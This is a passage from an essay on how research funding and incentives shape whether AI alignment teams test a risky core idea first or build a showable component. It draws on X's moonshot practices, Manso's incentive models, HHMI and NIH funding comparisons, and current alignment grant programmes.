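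In the running example, B is the pedestal. After two months, the team could demonstrate software that records a large model's activations, while two months on R might have produced only failed readouts. The comparison is imperfect because B may be worth something without R, and the team may have good reasons to build it first. But wanting something to show pushes the team towards B even if those reasons don't apply.

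### How does X get teams to stop?

X tries to find out early what would end a project. In Guizzo's interview *Astro Teller, Captain of Moonshots at X, on the Future of AI*, Teller said that his staff ask why an idea is most likely to fail and look at that first, for an hour or a day if necessary. When someone asked whether X could harvest energy from avalanches, the staff dropped the idea within half an hour because even ideal equipment wouldn't have captured enough.

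The Foghorn project at X is a larger example. Its team turned seawater into carbon-neutral liquid fuel using core technology that was relatively straightforward to build, but the hardest problem was making the fuel cheap enough to compete. X would stop investing if the team couldn't prove that this was possible within five years. The team eventually closed the project itself because it decided that X should spend its resources on projects more likely to succeed in the next few years, although it had not shown that cheap fuel from seawater is impossible. An alignment team with a deadline has to make a similar judgement.

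Teller says managers have to work hard to make people willing to prove their own ideas wrong. When X closes one of its more advanced projects, staff write a short case study on how they could have found the answer faster, without blaming anyone. X also keeps a database of closed projects and the reasons for closing them. If a project stopped because it needed a much better battery, for instance, X can reconsider it when such a battery appears.

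People can also keep working on related ideas. Rives (2022) reports in *Moonshot Compost* that Foghorn helped some former members start a carbon-removal company and led to two other energy projects at X, one of which X later closed.

Even so, X doesn't always stop projects early. Rives led Move, a logistics robotics project, and closed it only weeks before its public launch and first deliveries to customers. She thinks everyone knew it wasn't the right kind of project for X, but that their optimism and faith in each other kept them from stopping sooner. Many of her staff moved to other robotics teams in the Alphabet group, and she now helps manage X's early-stage projects.

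Little is known about whether this approach produces better results. Teller told Guizzo that the projects that have left X would cost many times what X spent building them. He gave no figures, and even if he is right, X's success could be due to its money, its staff or its access to the rest of Alphabet.

### Why should anyone pay for an early failure?

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) uses a mathematical model to explain why ordinary performance pay discourages people from trying new methods. In the model, a researcher works for two periods and can use a known method or a new one. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but if it succeeds, the researcher learns that it is better than the known one and can use it again. If it fails, the researcher can go back to the known method.

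The value of trying something new therefore depends on how much time is left to use what one learns. Suppose the known method succeeds half the time, while the new one either succeeds 70% of the time or never works. With two periods left, by Manso's formula, the new method is worth trying if its first attempt has at least a 42% chance of success. Extending the calculation lowers that threshold to 28% for five periods and 18% for ten. With only one period left, the chance would have to be at least 50%, the same as for the known method.

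Now suppose the researcher works for a funder who can't see which method they use, and the researcher could also choose not to work. If the funder pays for early success, the researcher will prefer the known method. If the funder pays for early failure, the researcher can collect the money by doing nothing. Manso's solution is to pay nothing for early success and reward success in the second period, so someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails.

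When the new method is very likely to fail at first, the best contract may also pay the researcher for that failure, because failing is then better evidence of having tried the new method than succeeding twice. The later reward must still be large enough to keep the researcher from doing nothing, and the funder must commit to the whole contract in advance. If the new method takes too much more effort than the known one, no series of short contracts will persuade the researcher to try it.

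*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested these ideas on 379 people in a laboratory. Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. A letter from the previous manager described a decent strategy for the business district, but the most profitable location was near a school and required a different recipe and price.

| Pay scheme | Participants who ended in the best location |
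|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 40% |
| Half of the profits from the last 10 rounds | 80% |
| As above, but the game stops after round 10 if early profits are too low | 45% |
| As above, with a payment if the game stops early | 65% |

People on the fixed wage explored a lot, but only 55% kept careful records of what they had tried, compared with 82% of those whose pay depended on the last 10 rounds. A safe salary may therefore be enough to make people explore, but not to make them explore systematically.

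The experiment assigned people to pay schemes, so it is good evidence about the schemes' effects in this game. But a session lasted only about an hour, and participants saw their profits after every round. By contrast, a researcher working on R may wait months for a result that is hard to interpret.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compares scientists funded in two ways. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private research organisation, funds people rather than projects. It usually appoints them for five years, is lenient at the first review, and continues funding for two years after ending an appointment. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) typically funds a project with defined deliverables for three to five years, and a scientist whose project fails has trouble renewing the grant.

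The researchers compared 73 biologists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with biologists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but depended mainly on grants such as those from NIH. They adjusted for differences in earlier funding and publications. Their estimates suggest that an HHMI appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39% and almost doubled the number among the most cited 1%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment, as one would expect if they were taking more risks.

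HHMI didn't choose its scientists at random, so it may have picked people who were about to do more adventurous work anyway. It also gave them more money, and they did not publish more papers per dollar. The study therefore supports a combination of generous, patient funding and freedom to change direction, but it can't show how much of the benefit came from tolerating failure.

An anecdote in the study shows how a funder's terms can discourage work on the hardest part. In 1980, the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked NIH to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, was almost certain to fail. NIH gave him the grant but advised him to drop the third project. He put nearly all his effort into that project anyway, knowing that NIH would stop funding him if it failed, and later shared a Nobel Prize for the work. Scientists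 who took the same risk and lost their funding are less likely to appear in such a study.

### What changes when little time is left?

Neither Manso nor Azoulay and colleagues consider a date after which success no longer counts, so the following point about short timelines is an inference. A reward for later success can make up for an early failure only if there is time to succeed later.

With a 20-month deadline, a researcher who finds that R fails can still complete the fallback, and the funder can reward them for that. A 14-month deadline leaves no time for the fallback, so a funder who wants someone to test R has to pay the researcher even if R fails. This attracts people who would rather not do the work.

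This hardly matters if nobody can use the finding. But the finding may still help persuade developers to delay a model, and then the researcher has done something valuable and may get nothing for it, because they have no later project of their own to reward.

The HHMI results support the same conclusion. The scientists' output didn't begin to exceed the comparison group's until four to five years after their appointment. A funder who expects AGI around 2050 can wait that long, but one who shares Kokotajlo's forecast can't. The second funder can still tolerate failure, but can't rely on that tolerance to bring the kind of benefit it may have brought HHMI.

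Short timelines might also weaken the temptation to do the easy part first. Someone who expects superintelligence in two years has less reason to worry about a promotion five years away. But they still need a salary until then, and most managers and funders will still ask for progress reports.

### Do people choose easier work when they are busy?

Researchers may also choose easier work without pressure from a funder. *Task Selection and Workload* (KC, Staats and colleagues, 2017) analysed more than 90,000 visits to an American emergency department, where doctors chose their next patient from a shared queue and could see how serious each case was. For every extra patient in a doctor's care, the odds that the doctor picked an easier case rose by 18%. If a doctor would normally choose an easy case 18% of the time, four extra patients would raise this to about 30%.

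Choosing easy cases helped doctors see more patients in the short term, because those cases took less time. But the doctors most inclined to choose them were slower in the long run and brought in less revenue. KC and colleagues suggest that these doctors missed chances to learn from difficult cases. The evidence for the short-term shift is stronger, because patients arrive at random and the same doctor can be busy one hour and free the next. Doctors who often choose easy patients may differ from their colleagues in other ways that make them slower.

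Applying this to research takes some care, because emergency patients are separate tasks and treating an easy one is useful in itself, while an easy task in a conjunctive agenda may turn out to be worth nothing. Doctors also usually get the satisfaction of completing a case within hours, whereas R offers none for months. If researchers react in the same way as doctors, they may therefore be even more tempted by easy tasks. A short timeline probably adds to the workload too, though nobody in the hospital study was working towards a single distant goal.

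Research on small wins helps explain the attraction of starting with easier tasks. KC and colleagues cite Teresa Amabile and Steven Kramer's finding that completing tasks makes people feel good, and Karl Weick's older argument that people look forward to this feeling and work harder to get it again. They also describe an experiment in which customers got a free coffee after filling a loyalty card. People with a 12-stamp card that already had two stamps filled it faster than people with an empty 10-stamp card, although both groups had to buy 10 coffees.

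A laboratory study by KC and colleagues also suggested that people choose easy tasks because finishing them feels good. This result needs more caution than the hospital findings because one of the four authors, Francesca Gino, was responsible for the laboratory data, and the other three say on the website Many Co-Authors that they have never had the raw data. The Harvard Crimson reports that a Harvard investigation concluded that Gino had committed academic misconduct, which she denies. Her co-author Bradley Staats writes that she had no part in collecting or analysing the hospital data.

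A team that starts with R instead of B can still have small wins if it divides R into short tests and treats each one as finished when it gives a clear answer, whatever the answer is. The two-week classifier test from earlier would give the team something to complete in its first month. But this works only if colleagues and managers also treat a negative answer as progress.

### What do alignment funders pay for?

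The UK AI Security Institute leads one of the largest funds for outside alignment research. According to the institute's page *The Alignment Project*, the fund's first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. The rules for applicants, given in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) and *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, make the fund much closer to NIH than to HHMI.

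| Funder | Length | What it funds | If the work fails or stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHMI | Five years, usually renewed at least once | A person | Two more years of funding |
| NIH | Three to five years | A project with defined deliverables | Renewal is difficult |
| Alignment Project | 6–24 months recommended | A project with agreed outcomes | The funder may end the grant and ask for some money back |

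The Alignment Project normally pays each month for work already done, and only after the researchers report on their milestones. It assesses whether a proposal is feasible and has "clear, tangible outputs", and checks the final report against the agreed outcomes. A team that can't complete its project has to go through a formal review, but may not have to return the money if it has valid reasons.

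Neither document mentions negative results, so whether a failure of R counts as a completed project probably depends on how the team describes the work. A team that finds R impossible hasn't delivered if the agreed outcome is a method that reveals what a model believes, but it has completed the project if the outcome is a test of whether a particular kind of method can work and the answer is a clear "no". The fund accepts papers and experiments as deliverables, asks applicants to consider risks, and wants research that goes beyond small improvements, so a proposal for such a test seems to fit its rules.

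Other funders offer longer or more flexible grants. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* is for projects of one to three years, with some grants above $5 million. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) planned to spend about $40 million over five months through *A Call for AI Safety Research*. The call covered everything from quick grants for model access to funding for new organisations, so a team could have asked for just enough to test R.

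But a funder's plans can change before a researcher gets any later reward. In February 2026, Coefficient Giving said it was winding down its Forecasting Fund while it still had proposals to assess. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting told applicants to expect fewer grants than originally announced. This shows why researchers may doubt a funder's informal promise to support them after a failure, although it wasn't an alignment programme.

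### What if a researcher's job depends on R?

Suppose the team's grant ends as soon as R proves impossible. Doing R first then saves the funder an average of 3.6 months of work, but each researcher loses an average of 3.6 months of salary.

This can affect even an honest researcher's decision. After one failed attempt, there is still a 25% chance that R is possible, and someone who would lose their job can find plenty of reasons to try again. They may blame the training questions, the choice of layer or the size of the model, and any of these explanations might be right. Rives's account of Move suggests that affection for a team can have the same effect even in a company that finds other jobs for its staff.

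The risk is greatest for a specialist at a small nonprofit with one agenda, because the nonprofit may have no other project to move its staff to if its main plan fails. Some of MIRI's staff left when its research push failed. The specialist may also have spent years acquiring skills that few other employers want, and Hill and colleagues found that work far from a researcher's previous subject tends to have less impact.

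### Biases on both sides

People who work on theory have a motive to believe that long-term research is still worthwhile when timelines are short, because the belief lets them keep doing work they enjoy and are good at. They may find Nesov's argument that AI could finish their research especially convincing, as one of his commenters suspected. They can also start to see every request for a practical result as the kind of short-sightedness that Ngo criticised.

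People who build things have an equally strong incentive to believe that finished parts matter even if the agenda fails. They can publish a monitor, show it to a funder and perhaps see a developer adopt it. They find it uncomfortable to ask whether the monitor catches anything that existing safeguards miss, or whether developers would act on its warnings.

Neither motive shows that an argument is wrong, but the numbers that determine the order are uncertain enough for small biases to matter. Under the moderate forecast, R should come first if B's stand-alone value is 0.1, but B should if it is 0.2. Nobody can measure this value accurately before B exists, so a builder could sincerely choose 0.2 and a theorist 0.05. Each could also choose the forecast that suits their work.

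As a precaution, people on each side could write down in advance what would change their minds. The builder could say how many additional lies the monitor would have to catch to be worth having, and the theorist could say what an AI research assistant would have to do with a half-finished theory to make it worth writing. A colleague with no stake in either answer should then judge the result.

### What would help, and what would it cost?

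A funder could guarantee the team other work if R fails. The lemonade experiment supports this, since people who faced early termination did better when it came with a payment. In the example, guaranteeing six months of pay would remove the researchers' financial reason to start with B. The guarantee would cost an average of 3.6 months' salary per researcher, which is all the funder saves by having R done first.

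The guarantee costs much less if the team does useful work in those months. With a 20-month deadline, the team should spend them on the fallback, which the funder would want to pay for anyway. The funder should therefore agree on the fallback before work on R begins.

A guarantee also protects people who barely try. HHMI can be stricter at the second review, but a funder with a short deadline may not have time for one. It can instead require the team to agree on its tests of R in advance and to hand over its code and records, whatever the results. This makes it harder to collect the money without doing the work, though it takes some of the researchers' time and needs a reviewer who understands the experiments.

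Funders could also pay for short feasibility tests before committing to a whole agenda. Given the earlier assumptions, the two-week classifier test would fail in 38% of cases, and the team could then drop R before spending six months on it. In 2% of all cases, the team would drop an R that was actually possible. Teams will be tempted to choose an easy test if only those that pass can get a second grant. The funder should therefore also fund the fallback for teams that report a convincing failure.

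The main difficulty is the time it takes to get funding. In the Alignment Project's first round, successful applicants waited eight to 10 weeks after the deadline for a decision, and its grants normally start at £50,000, so the process is poorly suited to a two-week experiment. A funder could give trusted organisations a small budget to spend without applying for each test, but it would have less control over the spending, and newcomers might find it harder to get funding.

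Finally, one team could test R while another builds B. The second team would have visible progress to report, and the first would not have to compete with it for attention. If each part takes six months and neither team needs the other's results, both parts will be done at month six. With a 10-month deadline, this arrangement is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.46, while a single team can get no more than 0.10.

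But the second team could have done something else. The table uses the same deadlines and values as before, and assumes that extra people can't shorten the 12-month fallback.

| Forecast | One team tests R while the other builds B | One team does B then R while the other does the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.586 | 0.586 |
| Short | 0.496 | 0.424 |

Separate teams are therefore most attractive when time is short, because they allow the agenda to succeed even with a 10-month deadline. But they do most of B's work before anyone knows whether R is possible, and if R turns out to be impossible, that work is largely wasted unless B has value on its own.

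Separating the testers from the builders doesn't remove bias either. A team whose job is to find fatal flaws may be too ready to announce one, and the builders may dismiss its findings because their own jobs depend on continuing. The testers also need to understand the methods almost as well as the people who invented them. If talent is scarcer than money, as Forethought expects, a funder that could pay for a second team might not be able to find one.
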